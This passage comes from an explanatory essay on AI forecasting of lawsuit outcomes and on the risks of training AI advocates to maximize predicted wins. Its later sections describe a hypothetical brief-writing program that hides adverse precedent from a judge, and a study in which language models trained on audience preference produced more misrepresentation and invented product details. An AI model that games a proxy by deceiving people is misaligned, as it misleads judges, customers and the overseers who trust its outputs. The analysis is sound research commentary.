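Aletras and colleagues had no access to the parties' applications and briefs, so they used the published judgments and removed the part that announced the result. The court had written most of the remaining text, including the account of the facts, which was the most useful section for prediction. The researchers acknowledged that judges might describe the facts in a way that suited the result, and called the text a crude proxy for the parties' filings.

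Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride made a broader objection in 2023, after reviewing 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) explains that many of those papers used the text of the final judgment to "predict" the verdict. Some of that text could contain the verdict, and even if researchers remove it, the remaining text can reveal the outcome. A judge about to rule for Ruth might mention the years she spent nursing her husband, while a judge about to rule for Paul might give only the dates. A model could learn that a sick husband in the judgment means a win for the lender. That would not help Paul's lawyer, who needs a forecast before the judge has written anything.

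Testing a model on old cases can also overstate how well it will perform in use. According to Chen, the later Strasbourg model's accuracy fell from 75% to 70% when it predicted future violations.

### Forecasting ordinary lawsuits while they are pending

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, avoided most of these problems. They sampled 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts across 12 US states. The cases contained 835,190 filings and court orders. At each document, their model estimated the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

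A language model first read each document, answered a fixed set of questions about it and wrote a short summary. The questions covered details such as the area of law, the damages claimed and whether a motion was pending. Another program then turned the text into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to documents with similar facts or arguments. The system compared these lists to find the 10, 50 or 1,000 earlier cases most like the current one, then calculated how often plaintiffs had won them. A forecasting model built from decision trees combined all this information, 98 features in total.

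To keep the model from using hindsight, the study excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after that document's date. It drew the similar cases only from those that had ended before the current case began. It also trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, because anyone using the model would be forecasting new cases from old ones. The model's input did include the judge's rulings on earlier motions, which a lawyer in the case would also know.

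The forecasts were right for 61% of the documents in the test. Always guessing "settlement", the most common outcome there, would have been right for 45%. Each document counts separately, so a case with ten documents contributes ten forecasts.

The model's confident forecasts were much more accurate than its others. When it gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of losing, it was right 95% of the time. But it was this confident for only about one document in twenty. When it gave the plaintiff a middling chance of winning, it was right about half the time. The paper suggests that many of the clearest cases are ones that nobody seriously contests. For example, a defendant who is almost certain to lose may never respond to the lawsuit. If so, some of the best forecasts are for cases in which an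 advocate has little to do.

Settlements are a weak point in the data. When parties settle privately, the court file often shows only that the plaintiff dropped the case. Lera and colleagues had to count these cases as losses, even if the plaintiff had received a large payment. They recorded settlements in 34% of cases, while an earlier study of two federal districts estimated that about two-thirds settled. Training an AI advocate on the same labels would teach it to treat a good private settlement as a loss.

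The model's accuracy also fell, to 54%, when it was trained on some states and tested on others.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Lera and colleagues used entropy to measure how difficult each case was to predict. Entropy is a number that shows how widely a forecast spreads its probability over the possible outcomes. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of a win, a loss and a settlement, then

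*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃).

If the model is certain of one outcome, *H* is 0. If it gives each outcome a one-third chance, *H* is about 1.10, the maximum for three outcomes. If it gave Ruth a 70% chance of losing, a 20% chance of settling and a 10% chance of winning, the entropy would be about 0.80, close to the average in the study.

High entropy means the model is uncertain, but it does not show why. The law may be unclear, or the court file may lack something important. In the storage company case, the email about the leaking roof could decide whether the customer wins, but no model could use it until someone filed it. The study could not separate these two explanations, but it found that injury claims and other torts were the easiest to predict, while business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest. Cases with corporate parties were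 also harder to predict than cases between individuals.

A simpler model used only basic information, such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage the case had reached. It was right for 58% of documents, only three percentage points less than the full model.

The extra information helped mainly with easy cases. Among the documents with the lowest entropy, the two models disagreed only 3% of the time, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements and the simpler one in 2%. Among the documents with the highest entropy, they disagreed 45% of the time, and the simpler model was right slightly more often. A likely reason is that the extra information consists largely of the outcomes of similar cases, which are a strong guide when nearly all of them agree but help little when they differ. Part of the pattern may also come from the sorting, which used the full model's own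 confidence to decide which documents were easy.

Waiting for more documents did not help much either. Forecasts made late in a case were less certain on average, but only because the cases that were easy to predict had already ended. Among cases of similar length, certainty did not change as the file grew. Some lawsuits were as hard to predict late in the case as they were from the first document.

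Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, found more value in a case's history, though in criminal courts and with a different task. Their model forecasts what will happen at the next hearing. They trained and tested it on 2,533 cases from one medium-sized American city, using 20 kinds of event, such as a judge setting bond or a defendant pleading guilty. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model predicts events that do not happen or misses events that do. The model scored 0.57, compared with 0.18 for random guesses weighted by how common each event was. A simpler type of neural network did just as well. Rosen and Culotta gave the model the number of events to predict for each hearing, which they acknowledge inflated its score.

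Rosen and Culotta predicted how cases would end. A model given the case history scored 0.57, and one given only the information from the first hearing scored 0.49. Some of that difference may come from the models' designs, but the earlier hearings probably helped. For instance, a guilty plea makes a trial verdict unlikely. Civil lawsuits may have fewer steps that narrow the possible endings this much.

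### Does it matter who the judge and lawyers are?

In the study by Lera and colleagues, information about judges and law firms added comparatively little to what the model could learn from the case file and from similar cases. Judges and lawyers may still affect outcomes, because a good lawyer's work may already be visible in the documents, and the results of similar cases may already reflect the habits of local judges.

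Who the judge is may affect the outcome more where the law leaves more to the judge's discretion. When a French judge decides which parent a child will live with, the Civil Code lists factors to consider but not how to weigh them. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studies this area for that reason, using 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts. It compares models trained on a single judge's past rulings with a general model trained on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as much training data. Models trained on one judge did not predict other judges' rulings well.

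These scores are less impressive than they look, because the courts chose the mother in 67% of the rulings and only the best models reached 92.85%. The inputs also came from the written rulings, so Medvedeva and McBride's objection applies. A model of one judge might partly be learning how that judge writes about a decision already made. Still, the models' failure to transfer between judges is some evidence that judges with wide discretion use it differently.

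*Data-driven law firm rankings to reduce information asymmetry in legal disputes* (Mojon, Mahari and Lera, 2025) ranks law firms by treating each lawsuit as a game between the plaintiff's firm and the defendant's. It adapts the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their contests. The model gives each competitor a strength, which determines its chance of winning. If one firm has a strength of 3 and its opponent has a strength of 1, the first firm's chance of winning is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. An algorithm looks for the strengths that best fit the results. The paper also adjusts for the type of case and for the advantage that defendants usually have.

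Stanford Law School's *When Reputation Isn't Enough* describes a study that ranked law firms using data on 60,540 American civil lawsuits and 54,541 firms. It reports that the ranking predicted the winning side about 60% of the time in tests where guessing would have been right half the time. Rankings by prestige, size or revenue had almost no correlation with winning.

This is good evidence that a firm's fame is a poor predictor of its results in court, but weaker evidence that the new ranking measures skill. If each side had one firm, the average firm appeared in only about two of the lawsuits, which is too few to judge it well. Firms also do not receive their cases at random. In Bocconi University's account of research on major corporate lawsuits, Alberto Manconi and Ekaterina Neretina report that star plaintiff firms may get cases in which a less prestigious firm could have done about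 as well. A firm that attracts strong cases will win more often even if its lawyers are no better than others.

### The disputes that never reach judgment

In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties usually settle when they agree about who would win, so the disputes that reach trial tend to be the uncertain ones. This is the best-known example in litigation of a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observed cases are not typical of all cases.

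Suppose Ruth and Paul disagree about whether a letter he wrote restarted the six years. The claim is for $30,000, and a trial would cost each of them $5,000. If Ruth thinks she has an 80% chance of winning, she expects to net $19,000 from a trial ($24,000 minus her costs). If Paul thinks her chance is 70%, he expects a trial to cost him $26,000 ($21,000 plus his costs). Both would be better off with any settlement between those figures. But if Ruth thinks her chance is 70% and Paul thinks it is 20%, she will want at least $16,000 and he will pay at most $11,000, so they will go to trial. They are more likely to disagree this much if the letter is ambiguous than if it is clear.

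Now imagine 1,000 disputes. A tenth of the clear ones reach judgment, along with half of the close ones.

| Plaintiff's case | Disputes | Plaintiff's chance of winning | Disputes that reach judgment | Judgments for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 400 | 90% | 40 | 36 |
| Close | 200 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Weak | 400 | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 180 | 90 |

Close disputes make up a fifth of the total but more than half of the judgments. If all 1,000 disputes went to judgment, a forecaster who knew which were strong, close and weak could predict 82% of the results. Among the 180 that do go to judgment, the same forecaster would be right only 68% of the time. A researcher who studied only judgments would therefore underestimate how predictable disputes are. A trial record can similarly understate a law firm's success. A firm that settles its strong cases on excellent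 terms and takes only the close ones to trial will win about half its trials.

The cases that the Strasbourg court decides on the merits are heavily selected, and the court does most of the selecting itself. Aletras and colleagues note that in 2015 it rejected or removed from its list roughly 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Their model's data lacked most of the weak applications because the court does not publish its decisions on them.

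Later researchers have refined Priest and Klein's theory. Plaintiffs do not always win half of the cases that reach trial, and a dispute can fail to settle because one side knows something that the other does not. The results from Lera and colleagues support the theory only in part. Cases that lasted longer were harder to predict, as one would expect if the easy ones ended early. But the clearest cases did not settle most often, as the theory says they should. About a quarter of the documents with the lowest entropy came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate entropy and about a third of those with the highest. Lera and colleagues attribute this to hopeless cases, which one side often does not fight, so the court can end them without a settlement. They also warn that part of the pattern comes from the entropy measure, because an almost certain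 forecast usually predicts a win or a loss rather than a settlement.

### What would an 85% success rate have to beat?

Pre/Dicta, a New York company, sells forecasts of how judges will rule. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the company claims 85% accuracy for motions to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the judge to end the case early. Pre/Dicta trained its models on 15 million federal cases. The models use information about the parties, the law firms and the judge, including the judge's education, political affiliation and net worth. Pre/Dicta looks for patterns in how judges have behaved in cases with similar participants, whereas traditional legal research relies on precedents and the facts of the case.

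How impressive 85% is depends on how often judges grant these motions, which LawNext does not report. If judges grant half of them, Pre/Dicta's predictions are valuable, but if they grant 85%, always predicting "granted" would be just as accurate. The article also does not describe the test cases or specify whether they came after the cases in the training data. It does not include how the company counts motions granted only in part, or whether most of the errors were on motions that judges granted or on ones they denied.

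It would also help to know whether the 85% covers every motion or only those the model predicted with high confidence. Lera and colleagues could have reported 95% accuracy by counting only their most confident forecasts of a win or a loss. Their overall accuracy of 61% is not directly comparable with Pre/Dicta's figure, because they predicted how whole cases would end and chose among three outcomes. But they published their baseline, test design and error rates, so readers can judge how good 61% is.

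Pre/Dicta also lets customers change the law firm, judge or court while keeping everything else the same, and see how the forecast changes. In a demonstration for LawNext, the company compared the law firms Greenberg Traurig and Susman Godfrey this way. One of the company's executives described machine learning as a way to get a probability from "identified correlations". If one firm tends to attract stronger cases, its name will be correlated with success even if hiring it makes no difference. Customers could therefore easily misread a difference between the forecasts as the benefit of hiring one firm instead of the other.

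A developer who wants to score drafts by their predicted chance of winning has a similar problem. In Lera and colleagues' model, the most important features were the results of similar earlier cases, followed by the types of party, the court system and the damages claimed. A lawyer writing a brief has little control over most of these. A model that distinguishes strong cases from weak ones can therefore still be bad at predicting which of two briefs will do better in the same case. Its predictions may also become less reliable once lawyers or software start writing drafts to score well.

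Law firms seem fairly cautious about these forecasts. Bardash's *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool* reports on a Law.com Compass survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 U.S. firms in the first quarter of 2026. Asked whether AI could accurately predict case results, 62% said yes, with some limitations, 17% said it was not accurate enough, and 21% were unsure. These leaders are probably the people at their firms most interested in AI, so other lawyers may be more skeptical. Bardash found that lawyers more often used AI's predictions to check their strategy and look for gaps in their reasoning than to calculate the chance of winning.

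## What goes wrong when a predicted win becomes the goal?

A forecast does a court no harm if a lawyer only reads it, but problems can start when a law firm or a developer always chooses the action with the highest predicted chance of winning. A firm can do this when it picks clients, advises them on settlement, chooses a court or writes for a particular judge. It can also happen when software picks between drafts, or when a developer trains an AI advocate on the results of cases.

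### Where winning becomes the target

Companies already sell tools for picking clients and valuing settlements. In CodeX's *Predict.Law* (2026), the transcript of a meeting at Stanford's center for legal informatics, Pat Wilburn and Dave Contreras present software of the same name for personal injury lawyers. A firm uploads a new client's intake form and medical records, and about ten seconds later the software estimates what the case is worth, based on more than 20,000 earlier cases. It estimated $133,000 for an invented client hurt by a driver working for Walmart in Miami-Dade County. Wilburn says the software helps lawyers decide whether to accept, decline or defer a case. One lawyer told the company that an email announcing a $173,000 lead would be a reason to stop everything and call the client.

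The software estimates how much money a client will receive if the case succeeds. The company plans to forecast whether cases will succeed, but the software doesn't do this yet. A firm that ranked clients by this estimate alone would put a $200,000 claim with a one-in-five chance of success above a $60,000 claim that was almost certain to succeed, although the smaller claim is worth more on average.

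The same software drafts a demand letter to the other side, stating the estimated value and citing earlier cases. The firm can then decide whether to accept an offer or sue. According to Wilburn, the software cites the cases most similar to the client's, which is safer than citing those with the highest awards.

Other products help lawyers choose a court or write for a judge. LexisNexis' *Data-Driven Insights* (2026) advertises analytics that identify the court with the most favorable precedents and find authority "tailored to their judges' preferred language". It cites a 2025 survey in which roughly seven in ten legal professionals said their clients expected them to use analytics. This is marketing, so it shows what the company sells but not how well the analytics work. Lawyers may lawfully choose between courts that can hear a case, and citing decisions that a judge respects is ordinary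 good advocacy.

Neither company describes picking drafts by predicted success or training an AI advocate on wins, so both are hypothetical here. Predict.Law trains a forecaster on results, about 70% of them verdicts and 30% published settlements, which brings its estimates closer to what courts and parties actually did. An advocate trained on results would become more likely to repeat whatever came before a win, including things that should not have worked.

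### Four ways a good measure goes bad

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it, all of which could affect an AI advocate.

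*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary error. Suppose a program writes many briefs for the storage company and keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Each prediction equals the brief's real chance plus an error:

*M* = *G* + error.

A high *M* can mean a good brief or a lucky error, so the highest-scoring brief will usually be worse than its score. Suppose the real chances and the errors follow independent bell curves, with standard deviations of 3 and 6 percentage points. On average, 3² ÷ (3² + 6²), or one-fifth, of any lead is then real, so a brief that scores 10 points above average is only 2 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because a developer who knows roughly how large the errors are can discount the scores. The highest-scoring brief is still the best choice.

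That reassurance depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large real differences, higher scores go with worse results at the top of the range. For example, a forecaster might usually be nearly right but badly overrate any brief that cites an invented favorable decision. The highest-scoring of twenty drafts might be a good brief, but the top scorers among 20,000 might all cite invented cases, so searching through more drafts would make the choice worse.

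*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the search goes beyond the cases the forecaster learned from. If human lawyers cite between five and forty decisions, and those who cite more tend to win, a program might produce a brief with 300 citations. The forecaster was trained on no such brief and may rate it highly, even though the judge may stop reading. The relationship can also change abruptly at a boundary. Suppose a forecaster has learned from Missouri state courts that asking for more money brings better settlements. Above $75,000, a defendant from another state can often move the case to federal court, where the pattern may not hold.

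*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an optimizer treats a sign of a strong case as a cause of winning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may score well because informative answers tend to be long. Rewarding length then produces padding. In litigation, lawyers with strong evidence might ask for early trial dates because they are ready and confident. A forecaster would learn to associate early requests with wins. An AI advocate that always asked for an early date would raise its predicted chances without gaining any evidence, and might reach trial unprepared.

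*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone with a different goal. Suppose an insurer knows that injury lawyers value cases with software trained partly on published settlements. It could insist on confidentiality for large settlements and allow publication of small ones. The software's estimates would fall, and so would the lawyers' demands. Similarly, if law firms buy the tool with the highest win rate, a vendor can raise its tool's rate by steering it away from difficult cases.

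### A predicted win, an actual win and a just result

All of these examples involve a gap between predicted and actual wins. Developers have a commercial reason to close it, since customers will eventually notice if highly rated briefs keep losing. They can test the forecaster on new cases, keep drafts close to familiar kinds of brief, and run experiments to see which features of a brief affect the result.

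Winning can also differ from a just result, and better forecasting does not change that. Paul might have a 95% chance of defeating Ruth's claim because she sued three months late. Even if that forecast is right, it doesn't settle whether he should keep her money. A perfect forecaster would also predict the court's mistakes, taking into account which judge skims the footnotes, which clerk is overworked and which omission nobody will catch. An advocate that maximized its predicted chance of winning would use all of this, so a perfect forecaster could leave the client's opponent worse off than a bad one would.

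A win is not legally correct just because a court granted it. A court can rule one way because a lawyer has kept a precedent from it, when it would have ruled the other way after reading the precedent. At least one of those rulings is a mistake by the court's own standards. Lera and colleagues recall that Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, defined law in 1897 as a prediction of what courts will do. Taken literally, his definition would make every win legally correct, so it cannot account for such mistakes.

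### When leaving out a case pays

In the earlier example of the Missouri decision against the storage company, suppose the company's lawyer uses a program that picks the brief most likely to win. The numbers here are invented. A brief that discloses the decision and argues that storage contracts are different has a 40% chance of winning. A brief that leaves it out has a 60% chance if nobody notices the omission and a 30% chance if somebody does, because the judge will then distrust the rest of the brief.

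Let *p* be the probability that nobody notices. The chance of winning after an omission is

0.6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.3*p*.

This exceeds 0.4 when *p* is greater than 1/3. A program that maximizes wins will therefore leave the decision out even if somebody is more likely than not to notice. For instance, if *p* is 0.4, omitting it gives a 42% chance of winning and disclosing it gives 40%.

The obvious remedy is to penalize the program when somebody catches the omission. Let *c* be the size of the penalty, measured in units of win probability, so that *c* = 1 is as bad as turning a certain win into a certain loss. Omission now pays if

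0.6*p* + (0.3 − *c*)(1 − *p*) > 0.4,

which rearranges to

*p* > (0.1 + *c*) ÷ (0.3 + *c*).

| Penalty if somebody notices (*c*) | Omission pays if the chance of going unnoticed exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.99 |

As the penalty grows, the threshold rises quickly at first and then hardly at all. It never reaches 1, because the bottom of the fraction is always larger than the top by 0.2, the client's gain if the omission succeeds. If nobody can notice the omission, the program never incurs the penalty, so the penalty's size makes no difference.

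This is a serious weakness because the duty to disclose adverse authority matters most when nobody else will find it, which is when a penalty for getting caught works least well. If the opponent has not cited the decision, they may have missed it, and catching the omission then depends largely on the judge. A judge with less time than those in *Tyler*, or an opponent with no lawyer, would make *p* higher.

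Training on past cases would not teach a program to avoid the omission either. The court may write about a missing precedent if somebody notices it, but otherwise the record contains a brief and a ruling for the client, with no sign of anything wrong. A program trained on these results would learn from the successful omission as if it were good legal work.

The program can make the same choice without doing this calculation or planning to deceive. It only has to write briefs of both kinds and keep the one that an accurate forecaster scores higher. A human lawyer faces the same odds but may also care about honesty, reputation and keeping a license to practice. These concerns affect the program only if its developers build them into the score or restrict what it may do.

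In 100 disputes like this one, the client would win 40 if the advocate disclosed the Missouri decision and 60 if the advocate omitted it and nobody noticed. The extra 20 wins come entirely from the judge not knowing about the decision. They are wins in the ordinary sense, and the forecaster predicted them correctly.

A penalty on every omission, noticed or not, would only have to exceed 0.2 in this example. But to apply it, whoever scores the briefs would have to know about the decision and recognize it as adverse. The penalty would also have to be larger in a case where omitting the decision helped more. Rule 3.3 does not require the lawyer to disclose the Kansas decision, so *c* would be 0 for that omission. With the same winning chances, the program would omit the Kansas decision whenever *p* exceeded 1/3, and could mislead the judge without breaking the rule.

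### The clients nobody takes

Private lawyers are generally free to turn away clients, and doing so deceives nobody. They have always estimated which cases are worth taking. Wilburn describes a lawyer at a Seattle firm who walked down the hall to ask colleagues, and a firm owner in Maryland who relied on memory. Software could make these estimates more accurate and still leave some people worse off.

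Suppose five firms each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good but unusual claim. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is about 3%. If they all rely on the same forecast, the chance is 50%. Each firm is as accurate as before, but a client rejected by one firm no longer gains anything by asking another.

New legal arguments are particularly vulnerable because a forecaster like Lera and colleagues' relies heavily on similar earlier cases. An argument that courts have not yet accepted has either no similar cases or only losses. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court dismissed a claim that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry, a right it recognized in 2015. A forecaster working in 1990 would have found little except defeats and would have been right to predict another. Rule 3.1 lets lawyers argue in good faith for changing the law, but a firm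 that accepted clients only by their predicted chances would rarely use that freedom. Fewer such claims would then reach court, and later forecasters would have fewer wins to learn from.

Better estimates might also help firms turn away small claims. At the CodeX meeting, Roland Vogl, who directs the center, pointed out that contingent fees should in theory give anyone access to a lawyer, but firms take only cases above a certain value. Wilburn replied that automation makes each case cheaper to handle, so firms could accept smaller ones. A firm that takes a third of a $30,000 claim earns $10,000, so it will decline the case if the work costs $12,000 but may accept it if software cuts the cost to $8,000. This benefit is plausible, but Wilburn offered it as a hope and had no figures on the clients that firms accepted or refused.

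### Old decisions, new forecasts

Forecasting tools learn from past decisions by judges and juries, whether or not those decisions were fair. Predict.Law treats age and gender as minor factors in valuing a claim. There can be good reasons for this, since a permanent injury lasts longer for a child than for an elderly person. But if juries in a county have awarded women less than men for the same injury, an accurate estimate for a female client will be lower. Her lawyer may then ask for less and the insurer may pay less, even though no juror has considered her case. A firm choosing between a man and a woman with similar claims would also have a reason to prefer the man.

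Settlements based on forecasts can then become data for later forecasts. Imagine a type of injury for which juries award $100,000 on average. The parties always settle for 10% less than the forecast, and the developer regularly retrains the forecaster on a new mix of verdicts and settlements. If *F* is the current forecast and the mix is 70% verdicts and 30% settlements, the next forecast is

0.7 × $100,000 + 0.3 × 0.9*F*.

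Repeating this brings the forecast to about $96,000, where it stays. The verdicts keep it close to what juries would award. If only 10% of the data are verdicts, however, the forecast sinks to about $53,000 because each round of settlements is a little lower than the one before, even though juries would still award the same amount.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because some lawyers would notice that juries were awarding far more and refuse to settle. A developer could also keep settlements separate from verdicts or correct for the discount. But the mix of data may be changing. Wilburn says several firms want to pool their case histories, some going back 30 or 40 years, and that a company that finds clients for lawyers may contribute 400,000 more cases. If most of those cases settled, the pooled data would better reflect what insurers pay but be less closely tied to what juries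 think.

### Why France restricted the profiling of judges

If some judges are more favorable than others, a win-maximizing advocate will try to get the case before a favorable one. Lawyers call this forum shopping when the choice is between courts. France has tried to limit one source of information that advocates could use to do this.

In 2016, the website SupraLegem let people compare how French judges decided certain cases. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), by the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, reports that some judges rejected almost all asylum requests while others rejected very few. Langford and Madsen consider this compelling evidence of bias, because the sample was large and the courts assigned cases at random. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, one of the site's two creators, writing as pommedeterresautee, remembers it as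 a side project for tax research that was never meant to score judges. The judges' unions told a government inquiry that such comparisons would encourage forum shopping, bring more requests to remove judges from cases, and put pressure on individual judges.

Parliament was then preparing to publish court decisions in bulk, usually with the judges' names. *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) proposed a restriction that became part of a March 2019 law. The law bars anyone from reusing the identity of judges or court clerks to "evaluate, analyze, compare or predict" their actual or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The amendment's stated purpose was to prevent rankings showing, for example, that one judge was harsher than another or ruled more often for women. People may still use the decisions to study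 the law or forecast cases without profiling the judges.

The main argument for the ban is that judges should follow the law without worrying about their statistics. According to Langford and Madsen, French judges complained that publishing figures under their names pushed them toward the average. A judge with unusual results may have good reasons for them. The statistics can also be misleading. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a judges' union, points out that software may label the presiding judge of a criminal court lenient or severe for decisions made by a panel whose members change at almost every hearing.

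The union also argues that publishing names endangers judges, and it wants courts to remove all names. It describes a judge whom another parent confronted at her son's school over an acquittal, but that parent knew about the case from the press. The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025) records that a government working group looked for harm from the bulk publication of decisions and confirmed only one incident, in which fellow vacationers demanded that a judge explain past rulings.

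Langford and Madsen accept that the law might have a legitimate aim but consider it far too broad, because it covers academic research as well as commercial products, and perhaps even traditional scholarship that associates a legal doctrine with particular judges. They argue that it violates freedom of expression and hides differences between judges that the public ought to know about. This is a strong objection if the asylum figures are right. An applicant whose chances depend on which judge hears the case suffers an injustice whether or not anyone publishes the figures. The ban makes it harder for well-funded clients to exploit differences between judges, but it also makes those differences harder to prove.

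How much the ban hurts forecasters is less clear. SupraLegem's creator says that judges' names did not improve the site's model. Names also added little in the American cases that Lera and colleagues studied, though they may matter more in French custody disputes. Lawyers can also still compare whole courts under the ban.

According to the working group, French legal publishers and technology companies avoid profiling judges, but hardly anyone checks, and people abroad can do it easily. The group recommended keeping the 2019 ban and removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from published decisions. The government included a plan to anonymize justice professionals in Article 10 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes*, but in June 2026 the National Assembly adopted amendments deleting the article. In *Amendement n° 26*, K/Bidi, Castor and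 colleagues (2026) argued that rich companies could rebuild the missing information while citizens and independent researchers could not. In *Amendement n° 6*, Houlié (2026) added that removing the names could weaken the rights of the defense. Deleting the article did not affect the 2019 ban.

The United States has no comparable restriction, so companies there can sell forecasts for individual judges.

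### The case for good forecasts

People also sue, refuse to settle and spend their savings because they misjudge their chances. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers are often overconfident about their own cases and that parties who reject settlement offers frequently do worse at trial. An honest forecast can show a client that a claim is hopeless before anyone has paid to pursue it. It can also help a litigation funder, who pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, find good claims that the plaintiff could not afford to bring.

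Shared forecasts can make settlement easier. In the earlier dispute over Paul's letter, Ruth and Paul could not settle when she put her chance of winning at 70% and he put it at 20%. If both accepted a forecast of 45%, Ruth would take anything above $8,500 and Paul would pay anything up to $18,500. They would probably settle and save a combined $10,000 in trial costs.

The result is different if only Paul has the forecast and Ruth is pessimistic. Suppose she thinks her chance of winning is 20%. She expects to net $1,000 from a trial, so she might accept $2,000 to settle, while Paul knows that her claim is worth much more. He doesn't have to lie to her to get this deal, but she would have been better off with the same information.

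Forecasts can help the weaker party if that party can get them. Wilburn says a firm representing injured people might see 50 cases a month, while a large insurer has records of more than 100,000, so a shared database could reduce the insurer's advantage. Lera and colleagues are more worried about routine cases in state courts, where companies that sue in large numbers often face people without lawyers. Forecasts tend to be most accurate in routine cases, and those companies are best placed to use them. One response they mention is to give both sides access to the tools. Even then, forecasts wouldn't help either side much in the hardest cases, where people most need advice.

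None of these benefits requires an AI advocate that maximizes its predicted chance of winning. Ruth can learn that her chance is 45% from a program that has no part in writing her brief.

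## Does training a language model to win over an audience make it less truthful?

The program that left out the Missouri decision was hypothetical, but researchers have tested real language models after training or instructing them to win people over. (A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a large number of examples.) The closest experiments are from outside law and involve customers, voters and quiz takers. They suggest that models often become less accurate as they become more persuasive, though the loss of accuracy can be small, and in some cases accuracy improved.

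### Customers who saw only the pitch

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For the sales job, the model wrote two pitches for the same product. A second model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different biographies, and each customer commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou kept only the pitch that most customers preferred and trained the model to make similar text more likely. In another version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments, so it could learn why a pitch had won. They trained the model on 1,024 products and tested it on a different 1,024.

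The training made pitches more persuasive, at least for Llama. After text feedback, Llama's pitches beat the untrained version's about 56% of the time with simulated customers. Real people preferred them at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

To measure honesty, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each message with the description, biography or article behind it. These are the results for false or misleading content after text feedback:

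| Content | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
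| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The relative changes sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Llama's 14% increase in sales misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand, and even that is doubtful. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 from the untrained model and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained one, so the whole difference comes from the first round. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing, because the number of posts containing it rose from about 17 to about 49 and hardly varied between rounds.

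El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. Across both models and both training methods, the unwanted behavior became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training and still attracted more simulated readers.

The pattern was weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Rates rose in 13 of the 20 comparisons. Disinformation on social media rose in only one of its four comparisons, but sales misrepresentation rose in all four. For Llama with text feedback, sales misrepresentation went from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every round of grading found more of it after training than any round found before training. This is better evidence about sales than the 14% figure in the paper's summary.

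Winning and lying were only loosely connected. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning hardly any more customers, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The grader is another source of uncertainty. It matched human judgments on 88 of 100 examples, but only 20 of those were sales pitches. When only around 2% of pitches are actually dishonest, wrongly flagging one honest pitch in a hundred would distort the results, and 20 examples are too few to detect an error that rare.

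One example shows how the training could teach a model to make things up. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not say what the case was made of. After text feedback, the pitch praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. The customers chose between pitches without seeing the description, so a false detail could help a pitch as much as a true one. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, but an instruction has little effect if the training rewards whatever the customers choose. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the training used customers' choices as a proxy for the quality of a pitch.

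### Persuading people about politics

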